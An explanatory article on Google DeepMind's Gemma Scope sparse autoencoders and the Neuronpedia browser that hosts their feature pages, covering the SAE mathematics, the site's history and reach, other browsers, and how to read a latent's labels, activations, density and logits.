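# Neuronpedia and Public Feature Browsers for Gemma Scope

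## What is Gemma Scope, and why does it need a browser?

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that researchers use to study what happens inside a language model. Google DeepMind released it on 31 July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of language models that anyone can download, and released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 family in December 2025. Each SAE rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The first release holds more than 30 million of these directions, and none came with a name. Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website, gives them pages that anyone can search and read.

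### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network. Gemma 2 2B, with roughly two billion parameters, has 26 layers, and Gemma 2 9B has 42. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each position separately.

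Both sublayers communicate through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream for a token is therefore its starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The paper also points out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore no more special than any other directions in it, so a researcher who wants meaningful units has to look for directions.

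### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

An MLP's natural units are its neurons, each of which produces one number. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on the study's interpretability rubric, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

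The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because few concepts are relevant at once. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the example of a model that draws on relativity for a question about Einstein and on eggs for a text about omelettes, but probably doesn't use relativity for the omelette text. If this explanation is right, each activation combines a few concepts from a very long list, and a method that recovers the list should give units that are easier to interpret than neurons.

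Newer work suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as interpretable as Gemma Scope 2's learned directions at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so across the full range. DeepMind designed Gemma Scope based on the older view, and the residual stream has no neurons to interpret in any case.

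### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Take an activation **x** that consists of *n* numbers. An SAE represents it with *M* learned units, where *M* is much larger than *n*. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call these units latents, to keep them apart from the concepts that the model itself may or may not use. (Neuronpedia calls them features.) The SAE works in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

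$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets nearly all of the results to zero. The output, f(x), is a list of *M* strengths, one for each latent. Each column of the decoder's matrix is one latent's direction. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its latent's strength, summing the results and adding a bias. The directions together form the SAE's dictionary, and *M* is its width.

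For σ, Gemma Scope uses a rule called JumpReLU. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1.0, an input of 0.8 becomes 0, and an input of 1.3 stays 1.3.

A toy case shows what the threshold achieves. Suppose that the activation is (2.8, 1.0) and that the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Before σ, the encoder gives them the values 2.0, 0.8 and 1.3. All three thresholds are 1.0 and the decoder's bias is zero. JumpReLU silences the second latent, and the other two rebuild the vector:

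2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.78, 1.04)

This is very close to the original. The older rule, ReLU, sets only negative values to zero, so it would keep the weak 0.8. A ReLU encoder could remove it with a lower bias, but that would also weaken the two latents that belong in the sum. The table compares the three options, with the directions held fixed.

| Rule | Strengths of the three latents | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
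|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | 2.0, 0, 1.3 | (2.78, 1.04) | 0.002 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.8, 1.3 | (2.78, 1.84) | 0.706 |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 1.0 | 1.0, 0, 0.3 | (1.18, 0.24) | 3.202 |

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs for this reason. The threshold determines whether a latent is active, separately from the estimate of how strong it is. On Gemma 2 9B, at equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs, which keep only the *K* largest values.

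Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents, known as L0, multiplied by a coefficient λ. In the toy case, the loss under JumpReLU is 0.002 + 2λ. A larger λ increases sparsity by leaving fewer latents active, but it reduces the fidelity of the reconstruction. Earlier SAEs used an L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of the latents instead of counting the active ones. An SAE can lower that penalty by shrinking every strength, which makes its reconstructions less accurate.

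Counting active latents makes training harder. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count for a given token unchanged, so gradient descent, which adjusts parameters by following the slope of the loss, has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the average loss from the inputs that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Raising a threshold slightly switches off a latent on the tokens where it was only just active. Each time this happens, the penalty falls by λ but some accuracy is lost, and training moves the threshold towards the point where the two effects balance.

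This loss does not measure whether a latent is understandable. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from a few parts is to find the parts the model actually uses.

### What the first release contains

DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in each layer it covered: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. It covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models, but only three layers each of the 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model.

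| Gemma 2 model | Widths at every layer, all three sites | Widths at selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 33,000 to 524,000 at layer 12; 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | 33,000 to 524,000 at layer 20; 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B | none | 131,000 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | none | 16,000 and 131,000 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

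Training SAEs of two widths at three sites in each of 68 layers gives 408 SAEs with about 25 million latents in total. The six SAEs with a million latents each bring the total past 30 million, though Lieberum and colleagues caution that many of these latents probably overlap. They also trained most SAEs several times with different values of λ, and including these sparsity variants, the release has more than 2,000 SAEs.

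Google DeepMind trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which the company compared to roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia, and used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few academic groups could pay for that, which was a large part of the argument for releasing the results for free.

Width changes what a dictionary contains. A wide SAE reconstructs activations better than a narrow one at the same sparsity, but it does not necessarily represent more concepts. A broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into several specialised latents in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. There is no single correct list of the model's concepts, and a user who searches for one concept may find versions of it at many layers, sites and widths.

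The reconstructions are also imperfect. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones while the model ran, and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. The residual stream SAEs did the most harm. The researchers conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the stream, whereas a single sublayer adds only a small part to it. SAEs trained on the base 9B model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version directly, so the thin coverage of chat models mattered less than it appears from the table.

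### Transcoders

An SAE at the output of an MLP splits up the result of the MLP's computation and leaves open how the MLP arrived at it. A transcoder addresses the computation itself. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its error term is

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2$$

where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. This helps researchers who trace how one latent influences another across layers. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents becomes linear, and they can read off its size. Attribution graphs, which map these influences for a single prompt, build on this property.

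The 2024 release included one suite of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B. At equal sparsity, they hurt the model's predictions more than the MLP SAEs did. Earlier work on the much smaller GPT-2 had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible causes, including an error in their own implementation, but did not settle on one.

### What Gemma Scope 2 added

Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 at five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of all five models. The first release had covered only three layers of its largest model. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers in each model have a wider choice of sizes, up to a million latents for the residual stream. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025)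 reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

Every dictionary now has a counterpart for the chat version of its model. McDougall and colleagues made each counterpart by further training the base model's dictionary on the chat model's replies to real user prompts. The few chat dictionaries from 2024 were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting.

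Many transcoders gained a skip connection, an extra matrix that handles the linear part of the MLP's computation so that the latents can represent the rest. Other dictionaries span several layers. Crosscoders cover four layers of the residual stream together, and cross-layer transcoders cover all the MLPs but exist only for the two smallest models.

Training also uses a new sparsity penalty, which grows with the square of the distance from a target number of active latents (L0), so the developers can choose the L0 they want in advance. Another penalty, on latents that fire very often, can eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens. The developers also adopted Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This is meant to keep general latents intact. In ordinary wide dictionaries, a specialised latent can take over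 some of a general latent's cases, so the general latent does not fire on some text where a reader would expect it to.

As of 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation presents the second suite as the current one and keeps the first available for work on Gemma 2. David Chanin, not DeepMind, made the Gemma 4 dictionaries that Neuronpedia lists under June 2026.

### Latents without names

A user who downloads either release gets a set of matrices. Training gives each latent a position in the dictionary, a direction and a threshold, but no description. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's launch post for the second suite, captions its examples in the style of "Layer 53, feature 50705". The researchers did not specify which concepts an SAE should learn, so it can find structure that nobody predicted, but nobody knows in advance what a given latent responds to.

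The usual way to find out is to run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where the latent fires. Google DeepMind demonstrated this in 2024 with a latent that fired on one word in each of several stock phrases. For example, it fired on "nail" in the phrase about hitting the nail on the head, and on "Croesus" in a comparison with that king's wealth. A reader can guess from these examples that the latent has to do with idioms, but nothing in the SAE confirms the guess.

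This is hard to do by hand for two reasons. First, latents fire rarely. In one series of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, about 50 latents are active on a typical token. With a dictionary of 524,000 latents, the average one fires about once every 10,000 tokens, so someone typing in test sentences would wait a long time to see it. Second, there are more than 30 million latents. Spending one minute on each would take half a million hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

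Even choosing a dictionary can require browsing its latents. The model card for one part of the second suite, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, suggests 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, and refers readers to Neuronpedia to see what sorts of latents each width yields. A public browser can run the text once, store the passages and show them to everyone, but the description of each latent has to be produced separately. For example, latent 131024 in a third-party dictionary for Gemma 4 31B has its own page on Neuronpedia, with "No Explanations Found" under "Explanations".

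## How did Neuronpedia come to host Gemma Scope, and whom has it reached?

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, a year before Gemma Scope came out. It began as a reference for the neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Lin turned it into a tool for SAE research in early 2024, a few months before Google DeepMind needed somewhere to show Gemma Scope's latents.

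### A game about neurons

Lin started from OpenAI's data and code for labelling neurons. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write labels, short descriptions of what a neuron responds to, and Lin was unimpressed by the results. He built a role-playing game in which people could write better ones. Players read passages on which a neuron fired, typed a label and received a score from a language model. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) mentions pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop. He hoped to use the players' labels to train models that label neurons accurately.

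By Lin's count, players submitted over 10,000 labels, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. An older progress update, in *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, gives a total nearer 20,000. Lin explained the scoring in his comments there. The scorer used the passages already known to make a neuron fire most strongly, and the game did not rescore old labels when someone found a stronger passage. A label could therefore win by fitting the known passages even if it missed everything else, so the players beat the GPT-4 of 2023 only at describing each neuron's strongest known examples.

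One Manifund user asked, "Can't the network generate the explanation itself?" Lin replied that it already did, and that the game existed because those labels weren't great. He later closed the game because it served one narrow research question and he wanted to help more researchers. Scale would have ended it anyway, since the first Gemma Scope release has about 3,000 times as many latents as the game collected labels.

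### The turn to SAEs

Neuronpedia was also short of money. Austin Chen, who awards grants through Manifund, had given the project its first $2,500 in 2023 for work already done, which he said would have cost several times as much on the open market. By 9 February 2024, Lin had spent all his grants and was covering the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week. He asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, including about $90,000 for taxes.

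By then Lin was working with Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and they put about 295,000 of Bloom's latents on the site. In March 2024 they set out the new plan in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, proposing to generate, store and label the pages for each SAE's latents once, for everybody. They compared the site to the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists rely on. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, paid for the first year.

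Lin and Bloom described themselves as cautiously optimistic about SAEs. Their list of frequently asked questions includes "what if SAEs suck?", and they answered that a public site would help the field find that out sooner. They also called their machine-written labels "not currently amazing".

### Hosting Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July with a link to an interactive demo "courtesy of Neuronpedia". Most of the feature pages did not exist yet. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges, working as Decode Research, had made about 20% of the 40 million labelled pages they planned when they asked donors on Manifund to pay for the computing. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. Chen also supported it but found the write-up sparse, so Lin added details he had held back in case DeepMind wanted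 them kept private. Pages for the three layers of Gemma 2 27B arrived only in November 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

Lin released the site's code and data on 31 March 2025, after pausing most other development for two months. Each new research project on the site had needed his small team's time, and he wanted outside researchers to be able to write the technical parts themselves. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries, or contribute code to the public site. Lin said the biggest risk was poor documentation, which could keep people from using what he had released.

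The rollout of the second suite, Gemma Scope 2, was similar. A month after its release in December 2025, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for some of the ten Gemma 3 models (five sizes, each in a base and a chat version). They expected the uploads to be finished by 14 February.

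The site's published totals give an idea of how quickly it grew.

| Date | Public holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Over 600,000 feature pages, for GPT-2 Small | *Announcing Neuronpedia* |
| March 2025 | Over 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations, in over 4 terabytes | Lin |
| January 2026 | Over 64 million latents for Gemma 3 alone | Chanin and colleagues |
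| Autumn 2026 | Over 5 terabytes, with search across 50 million latents and other vectors | Neuronpedia |

Gemma Scope probably accounts for most of the 2025 total, since Decode Research had planned 40 million pages for it. The autumn 2026 search figure is lower than the Gemma 3 count alone, so it is either out of date or covers only part of the collection. Neuronpedia also has neurons again. In November 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million of them from nine models, along with 1.3 million "community explanations".

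Grants still fund Neuronpedia. In 2026 it listed Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI safety fund AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Lin's 2025 acknowledgements also include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anthropic and OpenAI are AI companies whose research the site also hosts. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that the site has no advertising, no third-party trackers and no plans to make money.

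### The two demos

The first demo accompanied the release by Lieberum and colleagues. DeepMind's team wrote it to introduce beginners to interpretability. It opens with the idea that the inner workings of AI are a mystery because language models are "grown, not designed", and then lets visitors explore Gemma 2 2B. Visitors can hover over or click terms to see short explanations. People who already know what SAEs are can skip the lesson and go straight to the dictionaries.

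The warnings are behind a button marked "Caveats and Warnings" and the technical details are behind another, so a visitor can press "Get Started" without opening either. This keeps the first screen friendly, but beginners need the warnings most because they have no other reason to doubt a tidy label.

The second demo is for more experienced users. It accompanies the suite by McDougall and colleagues and concentrates on the largest chat model, Gemma 3 27B-IT. It presents latents that the DeepMind team considers relevant to safety and links to a notebook with code for loading the dictionaries. This safety focus fits the suite's stated purpose of helping researchers work on problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) (Google DeepMind, 2025). The team selected these examples from tens of millions of latents, so a randomly chosen page is likely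 to be less clear.

A notice on the second demo directs newcomers to the first, so beginners still start exploring Gemma Scope with a small model from 2024.

### PAIR's explorable

Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) publishes interactive articles called explorables. One of these, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), teaches the subject in order, whereas Neuronpedia's demo mostly lets people explore. The article begins with layers and activations, moves on to superposition, and animates an SAE at work. The reader then clicks on an unlabelled unit, sees the passages on which it fires, and watches a language model find what they have in common. Another exercise uses a latent for cats to demonstrate steering, which means strengthening or weakening a latent while the model runs. At the end, the reader can try this on a real model in an embedded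 copy of Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope demo.

This order helps beginners because feature pages show labels already written, and someone who has watched a language model write a label from a handful of passages knows that it is a guess.

The centrepiece is a map of 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope. Each latent is a dot, and a method called UMAP arranges the dots so that similar latents tend to be close together. A clustering algorithm sorts the dots into coloured groups, and a language model names each group. Many of the latents relate to programming, which Hussein and colleagues attribute to the mix of text used in training.

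The map covers one small dictionary of 16,384 latents, while the first Gemma Scope release has about 1,800 times as many. Hussein and colleagues can therefore mislead readers when they call the map's contents "the 16384 features of Gemma Scope" and invite readers to search it to see whether a given concept is present. A concept missing from the map may well turn up elsewhere.

The other problem is that UMAP distorts some distances when it reduces a latent's direction in Gemma 2 2B from 2,304 coordinates to two on the map. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that it can separate similar latents and place unrelated ones close together. In Gemma Scope, they found two latents about music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map distorted how close they were.

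### Browsers that other people built

Yan and colleagues made their own browser, the SAE Semantic Explorer, and published its code. Users start with a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things sorted into 53 categories like food and mammals. For each concept, the program searches Neuronpedia for latents whose labels have a similar meaning, by default keeping those with a similarity score above 0.5. It draws the results as a flattened UMAP map and as a network based on the original high-dimensional space. To build the network, the program covers the latents in that space with overlapping balls, makes each ball a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a latent. Users can click on a latent to get a link to its Neuronpedia page.

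Yan and colleagues tried their program on dictionaries of 65,000 latents from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Latents for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in the early layers and formed clearer groups in the later ones. A search for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. The Fox News result shows that because the program finds latents through their labels, mistakes in the labels carry over into its results. The researchers name this as the key limitation of their work.

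Chalnev, Siu and Conmy built a browser called EffectVis out of frustration with Neuronpedia. For *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), they measured which other latents become more active in a model's text when an experimenter steers with a given latent, covering all 16,384 latents in one dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. To interpret each result, they had to take a list of numbers from a Python notebook, look up the latents one at a time on Neuronpedia and add them to a list there, which was so slow that it limited how many they could inspect. EffectVis does this with one keyboard command and shows several lists side by side. They say it helped them develop their steering method, though they did not compare it rigorously with other tools.

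Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare, a smaller project, addresses a similar annoyance by letting users view two feature pages side by side. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the tool with an example that sets a latent from the base version of Gemma 3 4B beside one from the chat version. Users would naturally want this comparison because each chat dictionary was developed from a base one.

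All of these tools depend on Neuronpedia's data or fill a gap in its interface. Their makers could build them because the site lets other programs fetch its pages and labels.

### Goodfire's demo

Goodfire, an interpretability company, instead built a chat interface for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced it in September 2024. Users could talk to Llama-3-8B, see which latents had contributed most to the reply, and turn them up or down. Goodfire thought people had so far encountered interpretability mainly through papers and feature browsers, and would understand it better by using it. Because users started from a conversation, they also didn't have to choose among thousands of latents.

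Goodfire filtered out a large share of the latents it considered harmful, and safety researchers who wanted access to them had to write to the company. Neuronpedia's second Gemma Scope demo, by contrast, shows safety-relevant latents to everyone.

By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated both the demo and the API that let other programs use its SAEs. In November 2025, however, Neuronpedia had added pages, labels and steering for a Goodfire SAE trained on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire has since shifted its focus to neurons, and in November 2026 it published a browsable "neuron atlas" alongside research whose first author, Tigges, had earlier worked on Neuronpedia at Decode Research.

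Neuronpedia depends on grants, so it could also close. In its case, though, other people have copies of the code and can download the data, so someone could put the feature pages back online. To restore live testing and steering as well, they would have to pay for computers to run the models.

### Who uses it

Press coverage has brought some people to the site. Neuronpedia's home page displays the names of *MIT Technology Review* and VentureBeat in a row with research groups such as Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, covered the first release in *Making LLMs Explainable* and pointed its readers to the demo. An article like this doesn't show how many readers visited the site or how long they stayed.

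The evidence from teaching is similar. In 2024 Lin and Bloom recommended two training programmes, ARENA and MATS, to people who wanted to work on SAEs. Two years later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna featured a tool by Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from ARENA's course materials at the time. This shows that some ARENA students join Neuronpedia's community, but it is weaker evidence of how much the course itself relies on the site. For beginners, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) recommends a two-part YouTube series on attribution graphs, presented by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

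In June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported a record of 100,000 API calls in a day. An API call is a request from a program, and one person can send a great many, so the record doesn't show how many people used Neuronpedia. In a message quoted under the 2024 announcement, Lin had asked a user not to fetch latents "100,000 times in a loop" and offered to send the data directly.

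For the SAE Semantic Explorer, Yan and colleagues took 3,131 concepts from two lists and looked for matches at 26 layers. If their program sent one request for each concept at each layer, this single project would have made about 81,000 calls, equal to most of a record day's traffic. The figure of 100,000 is a peak, not an average. It also covers every model on the site, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic concerned Gemma Scope.

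Lin's other figure from June 2025 is easier to interpret. Users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs. At the time, the site could produce these graphs only for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope's transcoders, so every graph used the release, and someone had to supply a prompt for each one. But the graphs could have come from thousands of visitors or from a few dozen researchers with scripts, because the API could generate them too.

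In April 2026, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 794 stars (bookmarks) and 98 forks (copies that someone can modify) for Neuronpedia's code. Those are respectable numbers for a specialist research tool, but they don't count visitors who only read the pages.

Named cases are better evidence that researchers use the site. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) thanks Neuronpedia for an API that made the first explorations and experiments possible. Yan and colleagues built a program on Neuronpedia's labels, and Chalnev and colleagues looked up latents there until the process became too slow. These cases show that the site has reached interpretability researchers, but its reach among the general public, for whom DeepMind's team wrote the first demo, is much harder to establish.

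### What visitors learn

There seems to be no published study of what people learn from Neuronpedia or from PAIR's explorable. Traffic alone would not show whether a visitor left the beginner's demo with a sound idea of what a latent is or with the belief that researchers can read a model's mind.

The 2023 game came closer to measuring this than anything on the site since. Each player had to commit to an interpretation and received a score for it, though the score was based on a narrow set of passages. People who browse Gemma Scope today can read a label and agree with it without having their understanding scored.

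A study of another SAE browser shows what a proper test might involve. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour video sessions with users of SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort texts into categories. Each session began with a presentation on SAEs and a tutorial. Participants then practised on an example model and answered questions to check that they were reading the charts correctly. After this training, they examined a model that classifies news articles, looking for latents associated with the label "Sports" or with the model's mistakes.

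Those participants had a teacher and a check on their understanding before the task began, but most visitors to Neuronpedia have neither. A comparable study of the Gemma Scope demo could show newcomers a feature page and ask them to predict whether the latent fires on unseen passages. The site already has most of what such a study would need, because it can run a latent on any text a user enters.

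## What does a feature page show, and how does a user find one?

A feature page shows the public data on one latent: its labels, the passages on which it fires most strongly, how often it fires, and which output tokens it makes more likely. For example, Neuronpedia gives latent 28483 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B-IT, the instruction-tuned model, two labels about web browsers that don't quite match. The rest of the page helps a reader decide between them.

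### The address and the labels

The page's address ends in `gemma-2-9b-it/9-gemmascope-res-131k/28483`, which lists the model, the dictionary and the latent's index. The middle part stands for layer 9 (counting from zero), Gemma Scope, the residual stream and a width of about 131,000. The index is only a position in the dictionary, so latents 28482 and 28484 are usually unrelated to this one.

The page's address omits the sparsity setting, and latent 28483 in one sparsity version of the dictionary may not match latent 28483 in another. The page's configuration panel identifies the version by its L0, shown here as "average_l0_121". Anyone who loads the dictionary in their own code has to pick the same version, or the page will describe a different latent from the one they loaded.

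GPT-4o mini wrote the first label, "mentions of web browsers, particularly Chrome and Firefox", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the second, "Chrome browser and related products". The page shows the labelling method beside each model's name. The second label probably dates from November 2025, when, according to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, the site refreshed the labels for this dictionary and others. The older label stayed on the page. Users can also vote on labels and add their own, as described in *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's official guide to these pages.

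### Top activations and live testing

The top activations appear below the labels. These are the sampled passages on which the latent fires most strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted, and a reader can view each as a short snippet or in full. The highlighting helps a reader check whether the latent ever fires on the word "Firefox" itself, or whether Firefox merely appears in passages about Chrome.

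The strongest examples can mislead, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* warned in 2024, so every page also has a test box. The user types some text, Neuronpedia runs the model and the SAE on its own servers, and the page shows how strongly the latent fires on each token. For this latent, the user could enter "I opened the page in Firefox" to test whether the first label is too broad, and "The car had a chrome bumper" to test whether the latent has to do with browsers at all.

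Programs can run the same test on long lists of words. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) describes a latent from a dictionary that David Chanin had trained for Gemma 2 2B. The latent seemed to fire on words beginning with "z", so Lin tested it on 427 English Scrabble words that do, and it fired on all of them. This is a strong result because, in an ordinary SAE, a specialised latent for "zebra" might well have fired on that word instead. Lin would also have needed to test words beginning with other letters to show that the latent fires only on "z" words.

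### Activation density and the sample behind it

The browser latent has an activation density of 0.004%. Neuronpedia measured this on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens, so the latent fired about 126 times (between 110 and 142, since the page rounds the density). It fires much less often than the average latent in its dictionary, which would fire about 2,900 times in a sample of that size, given that 121 of the 131,072 latents are active on an average token.

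Some latents are so rare that the sample may miss them. If a latent fires on a share *p* of all tokens, a sample of *N* tokens should contain about *Np* firings. If the firings are independent, the chance of seeing none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

The table applies this to three sample sizes that Neuronpedia has used for Gemma pages.

| Sample | Tokens | Expected firings at a density of 0.001% | Expected firings at one in 10 million | Chance of missing the one-in-10-million latent |
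|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 passages of 128 tokens | 3.1 million | 31 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 36,864 passages of 128 tokens | 4.7 million | 47 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 238,145 passages of 512 tokens | 122 million | 1,219 | 12 | Under 0.001% |

The first row is the browser latent's sample. The second comes from Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 2 2B latent that fires on the word "label", and the third from its page for a Gemma 3 27B-IT latent. The real chances of missing a rare latent are higher than these because firings often occur close together. An article about Chrome might use the name five times in one passage, so 126 firings could come from only a few dozen passages.

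Samples have stayed small partly because they take time to process. Whoever runs Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), the program that produces the page data, chooses the number of passages. Neuronpedia's setup guide, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, uses 24,576 passages in its example and gives an estimate of half an hour to a few hours for a single dictionary, and Gemma Scope has hundreds of them.

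Low densities on the page also need careful reading because they are rounded. The Gemma 3 latent's density of "0.000%" could mean anything up to about 600 firings in 122 million tokens.

The choice of text matters as much as the amount. Both Gemma 2 pages use text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, academic papers, code and other documents, with the copyrighted parts removed. In 2024, Neuronpedia generally sampled a model's training data, but Google has not released Gemma 2's. The Pile is an even worse match for Gemma 2 9B-IT, because people use that model for chat. A latent that responds to a common user request might hardly fire on the Pile, so its page would make it look rarer than it is in practice. For Gemma 3 27B-IT, Neuronpedia sampled two collections of chat conversations instead.

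Short passages cause a similar problem. The browser latent's dictionary has a listed context size of 1,024 tokens, but the latent's page uses passages of only 128. The page therefore cannot show whether a latent depends on something 500 tokens earlier.

### Where the logits come from

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It gets these scores by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix, which holds one vector for each token. The logit lists on a feature page apply the same matrix to the latent's direction alone. If *d* is the direction (one column of the decoder matrix) and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the output matrix, the scores are

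$$\ell = W_U^{\top} d$$

Each score is the dot product of the latent's direction with one token's output vector. In a toy model with two coordinates, a latent might have direction (0.6, 0.8). A token with output vector (2, 1) would then score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a token with output vector (1, −1) would score −0.2, so the latent pushes the model towards the first token and slightly away from the second. The page shows the ten highest and ten lowest scores across Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens.

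For the browser latent, "Chrome" comes first with 2.44, and four of the top ten tokens are spellings of that word that differ only in capitalization or a leading space. "Chromebook" and "Chromium" follow, but "Firefox" is not on the list. This favours the second label. But the list also contains "cromado" and "cromo", which are Spanish for "chrome-plated" and for the metal. The latent may respond to the word "chrome" in any sense, or these tokens may score highly only because their output vectors resemble the one for "chrome". The bumper sentence would help determine which explanation is right.

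The tokens with the lowest scores have no obvious theme. They include "intptr", a programming term, and "Pagan", and none scores below −0.37. Bloom and Lin (2024), who proposed reading latents this way in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, found that the negative list is often uninterpretable.

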